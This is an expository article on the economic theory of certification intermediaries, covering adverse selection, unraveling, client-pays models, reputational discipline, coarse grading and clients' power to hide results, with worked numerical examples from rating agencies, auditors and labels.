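# Economic theory of certification intermediaries and reputational discipline

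## What a certifier does, and who pays it

A certification intermediary, or certifier, is an organisation that examines something and reports on its quality to others. Credit rating agencies grade bonds by their risk of default, auditors check company accounts, stock analysts publish opinions on shares, and garages test cars for exhaust emissions. A small group of organisations now tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A certifier's client is the party whose product, accounts or securities it examines, whether or not that party pays. Its users are the investors, buyers, regulators and others who rely on the report. Users turn to a certifier because they cannot judge quality themselves, which also makes it hard for them to judge the certifier. In many markets, the client pays the certifier. The economic theory of certification concerns what a certifier in this position will choose to reveal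 and what might keep it honest.

In their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) trace certification in the United States to 1848, when the Chicago Board of Trade set up a system for grading wheat. In 1894 an association of fire insurers founded the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. John Moody issued bond ratings in 1909, and the magazine that became Consumer Reports first appeared in 1936, with evaluations of milk, breakfast cereals, soap and stockings. These certifiers differed from the start in who paid them, and much of the later theory depends on that difference.

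### Why good sellers leave a market

The case for certifiers begins with Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example. An owner knows whether a car is sound or a "lemon" but a buyer does not, so sound cars and lemons must sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality.

Autor's (2004) lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, give a numerical example of the problem. A sound car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and a lemon $1,000, and their owners would sell them for $1,600 and $800, so every sale would leave both sides better off. If 40% of the cars are lemons, a car picked at random is worth $1,600 to a buyer, just enough for owners of sound cars to sell. If half are lemons, it is worth only $1,500. Owners of sound cars then keep them, buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price falls to $1,000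 or less.

With many grades of quality, the market can collapse completely. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price p up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average car for sale therefore has quality p/2 and is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, all owners will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No cars are sold at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

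Economists call this adverse selection: the terms of trade attract the worst sellers and repel the best. Akerlof stressed that the harm includes the honest business that never takes place as well as the money that cheated buyers lose. He also listed institutions that counteract it, including guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and the licensing of doctors and barbers. Two of his warnings apply directly to certifiers. Schools certify their students' talents, but the certificate is useless to an employer unless the school is credible. Institutions that vouch for quality also tend to be large relative to their markets, which can give them power with "ill consequences of their own".

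### Why sellers might be expected to reveal everything

A small change in the assumptions produces almost the opposite result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, supposed that a seller can prove any true statement at no cost and cannot get away with a false one, but may keep quiet or be vague. Grossman's example is a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller states that it holds at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and may as well give the exact number. The argument does not depend on competition or repeat custom, so it applies even to a monopolist who will never meet the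 buyer again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion in a model where a salesman can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best by disclosing everything.

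Unraveling is the process that pushes sellers, one group after another, to disclose the quality of their products. Autor illustrates it with an art market in which paintings are worth between $0 and $100,000 to their sellers, evenly distributed, and 50% more to buyers. Appraisals are free and everyone believes them. If every painting were for sale without an appraisal, buyers would pay $75,000, the value to them of an average painting. Sellers who value their paintings above $50,000 would then do better with an appraisal. Once they get one, the unappraised paintings are worth an average of $37,500 to buyers, so sellers above $25,000 want appraisals too. The cut-off keeps halving until only the owner of a worthless painting is indifferent. Autor calls this full disclosure principle roughly the inverse of Akerlof's, because good products drag down the price of bad ones instead of the other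 way around. Which of the two happens depends on whether sellers have a credible and affordable way to prove quality.

Unraveling can start only if somebody can check the seller's claim, and often that somebody is a certifier. In Grossman's example, a diamond seller can guarantee a stone's weight because an objective party can weigh it. A doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world can't guarantee it, because nobody could settle what "best" means.

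Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, and several of them fail in ways that matter for certification:

- **Proof costs money.** If the appraisal in Autor's market costs $5,000, a seller gains from it only when the painting is worth at least $10,000 to that seller. Cheaper paintings stay unappraised, and by Akerlof's reasoning they do not sell at all. The fee closes the bottom tenth of the market.
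- **Sellers may not know their own quality.** Buyers cannot then tell a seller who is hiding a bad result from one who never ran a test. A legal duty to disclose can even make this worse. Dranove and Jin give the case of a drug company that would run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish all of them.
- **Buyers may not be sceptical enough.** In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the players on the receiving end drew too mild a conclusion from silence unless they had repeated feedback.

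A certifier can help with each of these. It can spread the cost of expertise over many examinations, measure what the seller has not measured, and, if it does not need the seller's permission, publish results that the seller would have withheld. It cannot fix other failures of unraveling. For example, two rival firms may both stay silent because disclosure would sharpen price competition between them, and neither will then order a report from a certifier.

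### Client, user or third party

Under the client-pays model, the certified party pays for the examination. Manufacturers did this at the early Underwriters Laboratories, and bond issuers do it today under the name "issuer-pays". The objection to this model is that the client chooses the certifier and prefers good news. Dranove and Jin note that a rating agency may grade too generously to secure the issuer's future business. Economists call it inflation when a certifier reports a better result than its own evidence supports.

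Charging users takes control of the fee away from the client, but users can be hard to charge. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, discuss economist Kenneth Arrow's point that buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Investors who do not subscribe can also benefit from a rating, because subscribers trade on it and move the bond's price. A certifier that depends on subscriptions therefore gains when market prices contain less information. Dranove and Jin describe a similar problem with restaurant guides, which diners can skip by looking for the longest queue.

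Credit rating agencies have used both arrangements. They originally sold ratings mainly to investors, then switched to charging issuers in the 1970s. The reason for the switch is unsettled. One explanation is that the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 frightened bond investors, which made issuers more willing to pay for ratings to prove they were sound. The economist Lawrence White has objected that the same fear should have made investors more willing to pay too.

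Third parties can pay instead. Local health boards inspect restaurants at public expense, and the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest receives state subsidies. However, a certifier with outside funding may still need information, systems or people that only the client can give it access to. Stiftung Warentest used to order the products it tested directly from manufacturers, but began buying them in shops after it discovered that manufacturers were tampering with the samples. A rater of complex securities cannot bypass the client in this way.

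Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, asked whether it matters which side of the market orders and pays for the certificate. In their model, one seller meets one buyer, and only the seller knows whether the good is of high or low quality. A certifier can determine the quality and publish it for a fee. The two versions of the model differ only in whether the seller or the buyer decides to hire the certifier.

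When the seller decides whether to certify, the owner of a high-quality good buys the certificate and the owner of a low-quality good does not. The buyer learns the quality either way, because a seller who could have proved high quality would have done so. When the buyer decides, a missing certificate carries no information about the good, because it means only that the buyer didn't order a test. Certification then works like a spot check. If buyers always checked, no low-quality seller would ask a high price and the checks would be wasted, but if buyers never checked, every low-quality seller would ask one. In equilibrium, some low-quality sellers ask a high price and only some buyers check, so some of those sellers succeed in selling at that price.

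An example that fits the model's conditions shows the size of the difference. A high-quality good is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 50 to make. A low-quality good is worth 20 and costs nothing to make. One in four goods is high quality, and testing costs the certifier nothing.

| | Seller pays | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier's most profitable fee | 50 | 20 |
| Low-quality sellers who ask the high price | none | one in three |
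| Goods that go unsold | none | one in six |
| Certifier's average profit per good | 12.5 | about 6.7 |

When buyers pay for certification, the high price is 60, and a good offered at that price is equally likely to be of high or low quality. The certifier sets its fee to produce those odds because buyers will pay most for a test when they are least sure of the quality. Stahl and Strausz call this incentive perverse because the certifier profits from keeping the market opaque. Certification bought by sellers does not have this effect and earns the certifier more, so they conclude that certifiers will adopt it without pressure from a regulator.

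They make an exception for certifiers that charge well below cost, as subsidised consumer organisations may. When tests are cheap, buyers can keep sellers honest with occasional checks. This takes fewer tests than certifying every good product, so it is better for buyers to pay the certifier.

How far the result supports the client-pays model in practice depends on Stahl and Strausz's explicit assumption that the certifier always tells the truth. They set aside capture, in which a certifier comes to serve the client, because a low-quality seller would like to bribe the certifier whoever pays the official fee. That is true, but a client who pays the fee does not need a bribe, because the prospect of next year's contract is legal and can have the same effect. Stahl and Strausz accept that credit rating should move to charging investors if capture is significantly worse when issuers pay. Their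 result is best read as a measure of what would be lost in such a move. Even a truthful certifier may prefer coarse disclosure, such as a pass instead of a score.

### The basic reputation condition

Stahl and Strausz find support for their model in the car industry, where suppliers rather than carmakers request about 80% of the tests on car modules. They consider honest certification a fair assumption there because a faulty part eventually fails in use, and a certifier who cheated is likely to lose its reputation. Reputational discipline is the usual explanation for why a certifier would give bad news to the party that pays it. In this account, the certifier stays honest because it fears losing future profit if users stop believing it.

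The reasoning comes from work on product quality in general, notably Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). According to Rasmusen's summary of their model in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989), sellers maintain high quality for the sake of the profits they expect from future prices above marginal cost.

A simplified version for a certifier needs four quantities. The certifier earns a profit π in each period while users trust it. One false report brings an extra gain g. Users discover the lie with probability q, and if they do, they ignore the certifier from the next period on and its profit falls to zero for good. Finally, the certifier values a unit of profit one period ahead at δ units today, where δ lies between 0 and 1. The future profit at stake is δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to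 δπ/(1−δ). The certifier loses it with probability q, so it stays honest if

g ≤ qδπ/(1−δ).

If π = 10, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the future profit at stake is 90, and an even chance of losing it is an expected loss of 45. The certifier therefore turns down a gain of 30 from lying but accepts a gain of 60. The threshold is the same for a certifier that plans to lie in every period until users find out.

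The chance of detection matters as much as profit. If users discover only one lie in five, the expected loss falls to 18 and the certifier accepts the gain of 30 as well. Reputation cannot discipline a certifier that only just covers its costs, because it has no profit to lose. A certifier needs a steady income above its costs to keep it honest, and users or clients must supply that income.

The condition is a simplified illustration. It treats g, q and π as fixed, although all three can move with the business cycle. It assumes users never mistake an honest error for a lie, whereas Dranove and Jin point out that telling the two apart may take a long time, during which a certifier can build up trust and then exploit it. It excludes trusting users, who take certificates at face value whatever the certifier's incentives. It also ignores courts, rival certifiers, and rules that require clients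 to buy a certificate whether or not anyone believes it.

A certifier that answers only to its paying customers has only one reputation to protect, and leniency can improve it. Dranove and Jin cite the garages that carry out smog checks on cars in the United States. A garage known for easy passes attracts more customers, because the driver wants the certificate and other people breathe the exhaust. Many local motor vehicle departments respond by testing the inspectors anonymously, so that catching lax garages does not depend on their customers.

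## Why an honest certifier may reveal little

A certifier that never lies can still choose how much to disclose. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) showed that a profit-seeking certifier without rivals reveals only whether quality passes a minimum standard, and can still collect a large share of the gains from trade.

### How an empty certificate can earn the most

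The model has four steps:

1. The certifier announces a fee and a disclosure rule, which fixes what it will publish for each quality it might find. It cannot change either one later.
2. The seller, who knows the quality of the good, decides whether to pay for a test.
3. If the seller pays, the certifier measures quality perfectly and publishes what the rule prescribes. The seller cannot suppress the report, although clients in many real markets can.
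4. Buyers see the report, or see that there is none, and bid the average quality they expect on that evidence.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers value a good at its quality, an unsold good is worth nothing to its seller, and tests cost the certifier nothing.

The first case is full disclosure at a fee f. A tested good of quality q sells for q, leaving its seller with q − f. Only sellers with quality above some cut-off x pay the fee, so untested goods have an average quality of x/2 and sell for that. The seller at the cut-off is indifferent between testing and not testing, so x − f = x/2, which gives x = 2f. A share 1 − 2f of sellers therefore pays, and the certifier earns f(1 − 2f) per seller in the market. These earnings are highest at a fee of 1/4, when the upper half of sellers pays and the certifier earns 1/8.

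Now suppose the certifier reveals only that the seller took the test, and charges 1/2. If every seller pays, certified goods have an average quality of 1/2 and sell for 1/2. If buyers also assume that a good without a certificate has quality 0, it sells for nothing. Each seller then pays the whole sale price to the certifier, but would do no better by refusing. Buyers learn nothing about quality, and the certifier earns 1/2, which is four times as much as before and the entire gain from trade.

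An honest certifier may reveal little because it charges every seller the same fee. Under full disclosure, the seller of a poor good gains little from a certificate, so the certifier must either cut the fee for everyone or lose that client. A certificate that reveals nothing about quality gives poor and excellent goods the same price, so all sellers will pay the same amount for it.

Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, showed that the certifier could earn just as much from full disclosure if its fee could depend on the result. In the example, it would charge q for a certificate of quality q and again collect 1/2 on average. After the 2007–09 financial crisis, US reformers proposed that rating agencies charge flat fees in advance, because fees that rise with the grade encourage inflated grades. In the model, flat fees make the market less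 transparent without changing the certifier's profit or the efficiency of trade. Pollrich and Strausz assume an honest certifier, so their result leaves out the reform's main benefit, which is to reduce grade inflation.

The certificate in the example can reveal nothing only because every good there is worth selling. If quality is instead spread evenly from −1 to 1, with negative numbers for goods that harm the buyer, the average good is worth 0 and nobody would pay for a certificate that every seller can get. The certifier earns the most by certifying only goods of positive quality. Certified goods are then worth 1/2 on average, and half of all sellers pay a fee of 1/2. The certifier's income, 1/4 per seller, is again the entire gain available from trade, so it would earn no more by reporting each good's exact quality. This is the minimum standard in Lizzeri's result, which holds for a monopolist;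 competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

### What buyers believe about sellers without a certificate

The fee of 1/2 depends on buyers assuming the worst about an untested good. If every seller pays, buyers never see one and cannot learn whether they are right. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, give a simple defence of the assumption in a similar model. If sellers with the very worst goods stay out, which costs them nothing, the only untested goods are worthless and the buyers' belief is correct.

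The defence shows that buyers can reasonably hold this belief, but they can just as reasonably hold another. If they believe no seller will take the test, an untested good sells for the average, 1/2. If they also infer nothing from the purchase of an empty certificate, no seller will pay for one, and the belief again proves correct. The certifier can therefore earn either 1/2 or nothing from the same certificate at the same fee. A new certifier seems more likely to face the second belief.

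*How to Sell Hard Information* (Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2022) studies this weakness in a related model. The seller knows no more about the asset than buyers do and can hide a bad result. Buyers cannot see whether a test took place. The paper proves that any combination of test and fees that could earn the certifier nearly all the gains from trade could also earn it nearly nothing. It therefore looks for the highest income the certifier can guarantee whatever buyers expect.

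In their example, an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, testing is free, and the owner pays only to disclose a score. With an accurate test, the certifier must keep the disclosure fee just under 1/2, because at a higher fee the owner of an asset worth 1 might stay silent and accept the average price. Half of all owners disclose, so the certifier is guaranteed almost 1/4. Adding a middle score of 3/4, given to some assets of each kind, raises the guaranteed income to about 0.28 because more owners then have a score worth disclosing. The best test has a continuous range of imprecise scores and guarantees about 0.32, out of total gains of 0.5. A certifier without a convenient belief to rely on therefore has to give buyers some information, but still withholds part of it.

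*Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) shows that a certifier can earn more by telling buyers everything if it divides its evidence into several reports. In its example, an engineer tests building land. Stable land is worth 1 and unstable land 0, and three plots in four are stable. If buyers expect no report, a plot sells for 3/4. A favourable report would raise the price by 1/4 and has a 3/4 chance of occurring, so the owner is certain to buy a single report only if it costs less than 3/16.

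Now suppose the engineer sells one report on sinkholes and another on how compact the soil is. Each is good half the time, and the land is unstable only if both are bad. The engineer prices each report just below 1/8. If buyers expect no reports, one report has an even chance of raising the price by 1/4, an average gain of 1/8. If buyers expect one report and see none, the price falls to 1/2. A second report then raises the price by 1/2 if the first is bad and the second is good. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average gain is again 1/8. One more report is always worth buying, so the owner buys both and the engineer earns almost 1/4.

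As the number of reports grows, the most profitable set reveals the asset's value completely. For evenly spread values, it guarantees twice the income that any single report can. But this gain depends on how the certifier divides the evidence. If a taller building needs both good soil and no sinkholes, the engineer gains nothing by selling the same two reports separately. The result also requires buyers to judge silence harshly, which many participants in the experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin did not do.

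### When sellers know little about their own goods

Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, also start with an uninformed seller, but they assume that the seller places some value on the good, and so may keep it if the price is too low, and that each test costs the certifier something. They find that a profit-seeking certifier will choose a very precise test and price it so that only some sellers buy it.

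The certifier benefits from having untested sellers in the market. If everyone took the test, buyers would infer that a seller who disclosed no result had done poorly, which is known as unraveling. When some sellers remain untested, a seller with a poor result can withhold it and pass for one of them. This option makes the test more attractive, so the certifier can charge more for it.

An example shows what buyers lose from this. Quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the seller values the good half as much as buyers do, and a test costs the certifier less than 1/4. The table compares an exact test with a coarser one that gives the same grade to all quality below 1/2 and exact scores above that.

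| | Exact test | Coarser test |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier's best fee | 9/32 | 1/4 |
| Sellers who buy the test | eight in nine | all |
| Sellers who publish a result | two in three | all |
| Certifier's income per seller, before costs | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Share of the variation in quality that prices reflect | 75% | 87.5% |

The certifier prefers the exact test only because it saves the cost of one test in nine. A regulator who wanted informed buyers would choose the coarser test. Asseyer and Weksler point out that credit ratings have about 20 steps and that only about half of US municipal bonds are rated. This fits the theory, though cities may have other reasons to go without a rating.

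Celik and Strausz study the case in between, where the seller knows something about quality but not everything. A certifier can then inform buyers by screening sellers, which means getting them to reveal what they already know, or by gathering new evidence. They find that a monopoly certifier screens fully but gathers too little new evidence.

In the main example, a seller knows only the probability θ that the good is of high quality, and θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer wants two units of a high-quality good but only one of a low-quality good, so information helps the buyer decide how many to buy. Average gains from trade are 1/4 if the buyer knows nothing, 1/3 if the buyer knows θ, and 1/2 if the buyer knows the true quality.

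The certifier sells an empty certificate at every price from 0 to 1 and publishes what each seller paid. Buyers take a payment of θ² to mean a probability of θ, and at that belief the good earns its seller exactly θ². Sellers therefore make zero profit at any price and have no reason to mislead. The certifier collects 1/3 on average, and buyers learn everything that sellers know. But because sellers are indifferent between the honest price and any other, the scheme looks more fragile than its profit suggests.

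Real tests would raise total gains to 1/2, but the certifier could not keep all of the increase. Sellers with a high θ are more likely to get a favourable result, so they would be tempted by a real test priced for sellers with a low θ. To prevent this, the certifier has to leave high-θ sellers some profit. In this example, it would have to give up so much that its best choice is to gather no new evidence. When information is valuable enough, however, sellers with good prospects get a fully revealing test. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should encourage certifiers to gather evidence and worry less about how well they screen.

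### When quality has to be produced

So far quality has been fixed before the certifier arrives. If a producer can choose it, a certificate that reveals nothing about quality becomes worthless, because a producer who gets the same price for any quality will make the cheapest good possible.

Albano and Lizzeri (1997), in *A Monopolistic Market for Certification*, found that a monopoly certifier publishes noisy signals of quality, which reward better goods without revealing their exact quality. Producers make better goods than they would without a certifier, but not as good as they would if buyers could see quality themselves. The outcome is the same as if a single powerful buyer had set the terms of purchase. Such a buyer asks for less quality than is efficient because this reduces the profit it must leave to the most capable producers.

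More informative certificates also give producers a reason to bribe the certifier, because a producer can gain from a false certificate once certificates have to reward quality. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier whose certificate reveals nothing.

### How coarse grades can inform the public better

Coarse disclosure is also common among certifiers that do not seek profit. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) count 363 environmental label schemes, 209 run by non-profit organisations and only 42 by for-profit firms. They suggest that a certifier that aims only to inform the public should still withhold some of what it measures, because this draws middling clients into certification.

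In their model, the seller knows the good's quality, and applying for a certificate takes time and trouble. Under exact grading, a middling seller may find that an accurate middling score is not worth the effort. Under pass-fail grading, the same seller shares a grade with excellent ones and has more reason to apply. The table gives their results for quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an application cost of 0.4. The error is the average squared gap between a good's true quality and what buyers expect. Without certification, it would be 0.083.

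| Grading scheme | Sellers who apply | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass-fail, with a pass mark of 0.5 | top 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass from 0.4 to 0.8, exact scores above | top 60% | 0.011 |

In this example, exact scores inform buyers more than pass-fail grades do when the application cost is below about 0.31, because enough sellers then apply for exact scores. But Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove more generally that the most informative voluntary scheme always withholds some information. Depending on the distribution of quality, that scheme is either pass-fail or a mixed scheme like the one in the last row.

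If coarse grades exist to attract clients, certifiers should not need them when certification is mandatory. Of the 174 voluntary labels in developed countries for which Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data, only 5 had exact grades or more than a few levels. All 5 mandatory labels in their data had fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. The data include only five mandatory labels, however, and governments may make labels mandatory where quality is easy to measure. Participation is also a limited measure of a label's success. Asseyer and Weksler report that Energy Star covers 96% of the US dishwasher market, so the label can do little to help a buyer choose between dishwashers.

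The pass mark matters as much as the number of grades. *Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) finds that simple rules such as pass-fail are optimal under standard assumptions when certificates must also encourage producers to improve. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) predicts that pass-fail tests will dominate when sellers choose the test, but finds that a planner could improve the market by raising the pass mark.

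Sellers may have their own reasons to like imprecise certificates. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025), two competing sellers earned more with a noisy certifier than with an accurate one. Accurate certificates can show that two products are of equal quality, which leaves their sellers to compete on price alone.

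### Telling a coarse report from an inflated one

A coarse report withholds part of what the certifier knows but, unlike an inflated one, does not overstate the good's quality. If the pass mark is 0.5, a good of quality 0.51 passes and sells for 0.75, the average quality of all goods that pass. Its certificate is coarse but true, because it means only that quality is above 0.5. A certificate given to a good of quality 0.49 would be inflated.

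The middle score in the example by Ali and colleagues is harder to classify. Every asset is worth either 0 or 1, and in their three-score test the certifier gives a score of 3/4 to one in nine worthless assets and one in three valuable ones. Three in four of the assets with that score are worth 1, so a buyer who takes the score at face value and pays 3/4 pays a fair price on average, even though the score seems inflated for the worthless assets that receive it.

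If the test is too blunt to separate these assets, the score matches exactly what the evidence supports. The doubtful case is a certifier that measures an asset precisely, finds it worthless, and then randomly publishes either 0 or 3/4. This is still coarse disclosure if the certifier announces the rule and follows it, because a score of 3/4 means only that the asset belongs to a group in which three in four are good. If the certifier quietly gives that score to one in three worthless assets, the score is inflated, because only half of the group is good and buyers overpay by 1/4.

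No single certificate can show which of the two has happened, so users would have to follow many assets with the same score and count how many turned out to be worthless. This weakens reputational discipline, because a score of 3/4 on a worthless asset does not prove that the certifier was dishonest, whereas an exact score of 1 would expose it immediately.

Pass-fail grades also concentrate the temptation to cheat at the pass mark. In the example with a pass mark of 0.5, wrongly passing a good of quality 0.49 raises its price from 0.25 to 0.75. Under exact scoring, reporting its quality as 0.51 would gain the seller only 0.02.

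## Who owns the result, and who may hide it

An accurate certificate doesn't inform the public if the client keeps it private. Whoever owns a result can decide whether to publish, delay, redact or withhold it. In 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) issued its first corporate governance rating of a US company, the mortgage firm Fannie Mae. Each company decided whether to make its rating public, and S&P promised not to reveal who had asked for one. *The Ownership of Ratings* (Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada, 2007) reports that, by S&P's own account, most companies kept their ratings private.

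Certifiers and clients divide ownership in four main ways:

| Arrangement | What users see after a bad result |
|---|---|
| The certifier always publishes | The result |
| The client may veto publication | Nothing |
| The client sees the result, then pays to release it | Nothing |
| The client may redact, but the certifier may say so | A report with a marked gap |

A certifier can change its disclosure rules. The SAT, a US university entrance test, used to report all of a student's attempts, but in 2009 it began letting students choose which scores colleges would see. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) recount in *Fear of Rejection?* that critics asked whether this was a response to the ACT, a rival test that already had a similar policy.

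Credit rating agencies often let clients see a result before paying to release it. Ali and colleagues describe how an agency gives the issuer an informal preliminary rating, and the issuer then decides whether to complete the process. The agency typically collects its full fee only if it issues the rating, but it sometimes receives a "breakup fee" for the work. Investors do not learn of preliminary ratings that issuers reject, which makes rating shopping possible.

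Redaction differs from a veto only if users can see that something is missing. If the certifier may not disclose the redaction, users will mistake the shortened report for a complete one, and the client can in effect veto the most unfavorable findings.

### When silence gives a bad result away

Unraveling makes a veto over disclosure worthless only if users know that a result exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studies managers who withhold news that would move their firm's share price. A manager with bad news can pass for one with no news, because a manager who has no news cannot prove it.

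Suppose quality is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and half of all clients have taken a test. Users know that half were tested but not which ones. If users drew no conclusion from silence, a silent client's good would sell for 0.5, and every tested client below 0.5 would stay silent. That would lower the average quality of silent clients to about 0.42. Tested clients between 0.42 and 0.5 would then do better by publishing, which would lower the average a little more. The process stops at about 0.41, where the price of a silent client's good equals the quality of the best tested client who stays silent.

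The general formula follows from the equilibrium condition given by Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Let u be the share of clients without a test and T the quality below which tested clients stay silent. The silent group then contains u untested clients with an average quality of 1/2, and (1 − u)T tested clients with an average of T/2. Setting T equal to the average quality of the whole group gives

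T = √u/(1 + √u).

| Share of clients tested | Tested clients who hide their result | Hidden results as a share of all clients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 21% |
| 75% | 33% | 25% |
| 90% | 24% | 22% |
| 99% | 9% | 9% |
| 100% | none | none |

As testing spreads, a tested client becomes less likely to hide its result. But the total number of hidden results rises until three in four clients take the test, because there are more results to hide, and then falls. Even when 99% of clients take the test, about one in eleven of those tested can still hide their results by passing as untested.

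In this example, users allow for hidden results in the price they pay, so they do not lose money on average. Untested clients bear the cost. When half of clients take the test, untested goods and goods with hidden results both sell for 0.41, although on average the first are worth 0.5 and the second 0.21. Users who assumed that no results were hidden would pay 0.5 for both and lose money.

Firms hide results more often than the model predicts in some cases and less often in others. In this example, fewer than half of tested clients ever hide their results, but S&P reported that most of its governance clients did. Some of those clients may have wanted the assessment for internal use. Smith notes, however, that managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour.

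### Why a certifier would let clients hide results

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues asked when a certifier would choose to give clients ownership of their results. In their model, each client has only a rough estimate of its quality, while the certifier can measure it exactly at a cost. The certifier chooses its fees, its disclosure rule and whether to keep secret that a client has hired it. Once the result is known, the two sides can renegotiate whether to publish it.

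Renegotiation rules out the empty certificate from Lizzeri's model. If a certifier promised to reveal nothing about quality, a client with an above-average result would pay extra to publish it, and the certifier would accept. The certifier and client will always agree to publish a result that is better than users assume of clients who publish nothing, and to hide one that is worse.

Clients hide results only when two conditions are met. First, the hiring must be secret. Otherwise users know that a silent client has a result, and unraveling leads clients to disclose every result. Second, clients must be unsure of their own quality when they order the rating, because a client that knew its quality would not pay for a result it was going to hide. This is true even if the certifier's measurements contain errors, so fear of unfairly low ratings does not explain why certifiers let clients veto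 disclosure.

Competition determines who owns the test result. When quality is evenly distributed, a monopolist certifier keeps ownership. It tests every client without charge and then sells each one the release of its result. Since every client has been tested, users treat a missing result as a sign of the lowest quality, and a client will pay the full value of its good to have its result released. The monopolist even tests clients whose goods are worth less than the test costs, because if it turned them away, users would think less badly of goods with no result and its other clients would pay less.

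Competing certifiers cannot collect these profits, because a rival would undercut them. They charge what the test costs and let the client own the result. To illustrate the effects, we can solve the model's equations for a case where a client's estimate of its own quality can be wrong by up to 0.2 and a test costs 0.1.

| | Monopolist | Competitors, client owns the result | Competitors, publication compulsory |
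|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who get a rating | 100% | 78% | 75% |
| Clients with a published rating | 100% | 76% | 75% |

When raters compete and clients own the results, only clients who estimate their own quality at above 0.22 order a rating, and they hide any result below 0.14. Clients in this model use this veto whenever the possible error in their estimate is larger than the cost of a test. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues see some support for this in S&P's governance ratings, because most of the clients were outside the US and the UK, in countries where governance quality was more uncertain.

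The veto does little damage in this case because only about 2% of clients hide a result, compared with 21% in the example based on Dye's model at the same level of secrecy. The rates differ because untested clients here are mostly those who expect a poor rating, so silence already looks bad, whereas in the earlier example untested clients are as good as any others. A veto is therefore most valuable to a client with a bad result when many good clients have innocent reasons for not having a test. For example, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues mention that some firms may not know the certifier exists.

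### Paying for the test and paying for its release

Ali and colleagues distinguish two fees that a single price can obscure. The client pays a testing fee for the examination whatever the result, and a disclosure fee only if they release the result.

In Ali and colleagues' example of an asset worth 0 or 1, an accurate test guarantees the certifier almost the same income from a testing fee just under 1/4 as from a disclosure fee just under 1/2. But a certifier that relies on a disclosure fee earns nothing from a bad result, so it prefers a test with middling scores. Ali and colleagues find that the certifier's best scheme always includes a disclosure fee. The flat advance fees that US reformers proposed for rating agencies are testing fees, so they remove this incentive, but the agencies would still hope for repeat business.

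Clients pay these fees even when ratings don't benefit them as a group. In a simple example, a bond is equally likely to be worth 100 or 80, investors care only about its average return, and a rating costs 2. Without ratings, every bond sells for 90. If issuers had to publish their ratings, the average price would still be 90, so no issuer would pay 2 for one.

Now suppose that issuers may hide a bad rating and investors expect no ratings. An issuer who buys a rating sells for 100 if it is good and hides it and sells for 90 if it is bad, an average of 95, or 93 after the fee. Every issuer therefore buys a rating. Investors come to expect this, the price of an unrated bond falls to 80, and issuers end up with an average of 88 after the fee. They would all be better off without ratings, but an issuer who stopped buying them would get only 80, because it could not prove that it wasn't hiding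 a bad rating.

The example simplifies one in Cole and Cooley's *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (2023). They conclude that the client-pays model can be efficient if issuers must reveal what the agency found. If issuers can choose whether to reveal it, investors see a distorted selection of ratings and issuers may spend too much on them. In an earlier version, Cole and Cooley (2014) described the distortion as permanent, because purchasers of ratings need not reveal them. Investors who buy ratings can also withhold them, so changing who pays does not by itself ensure disclosure. Cole and Cooley are otherwise fairly confident that reputation keeps ratings accurate. Cooley used to sit on the board of S&P's ratings business.

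### Publishing the fact of every test

One remedy lets clients keep their veto over publishing results but makes public the fact that each test took place, for instance in a register. Users would then know which silent clients were hiding a result. In the example where half of clients take a test, every tested client would publish its result, and the price of untested goods would rise from 0.41 to their true average of 0.5.

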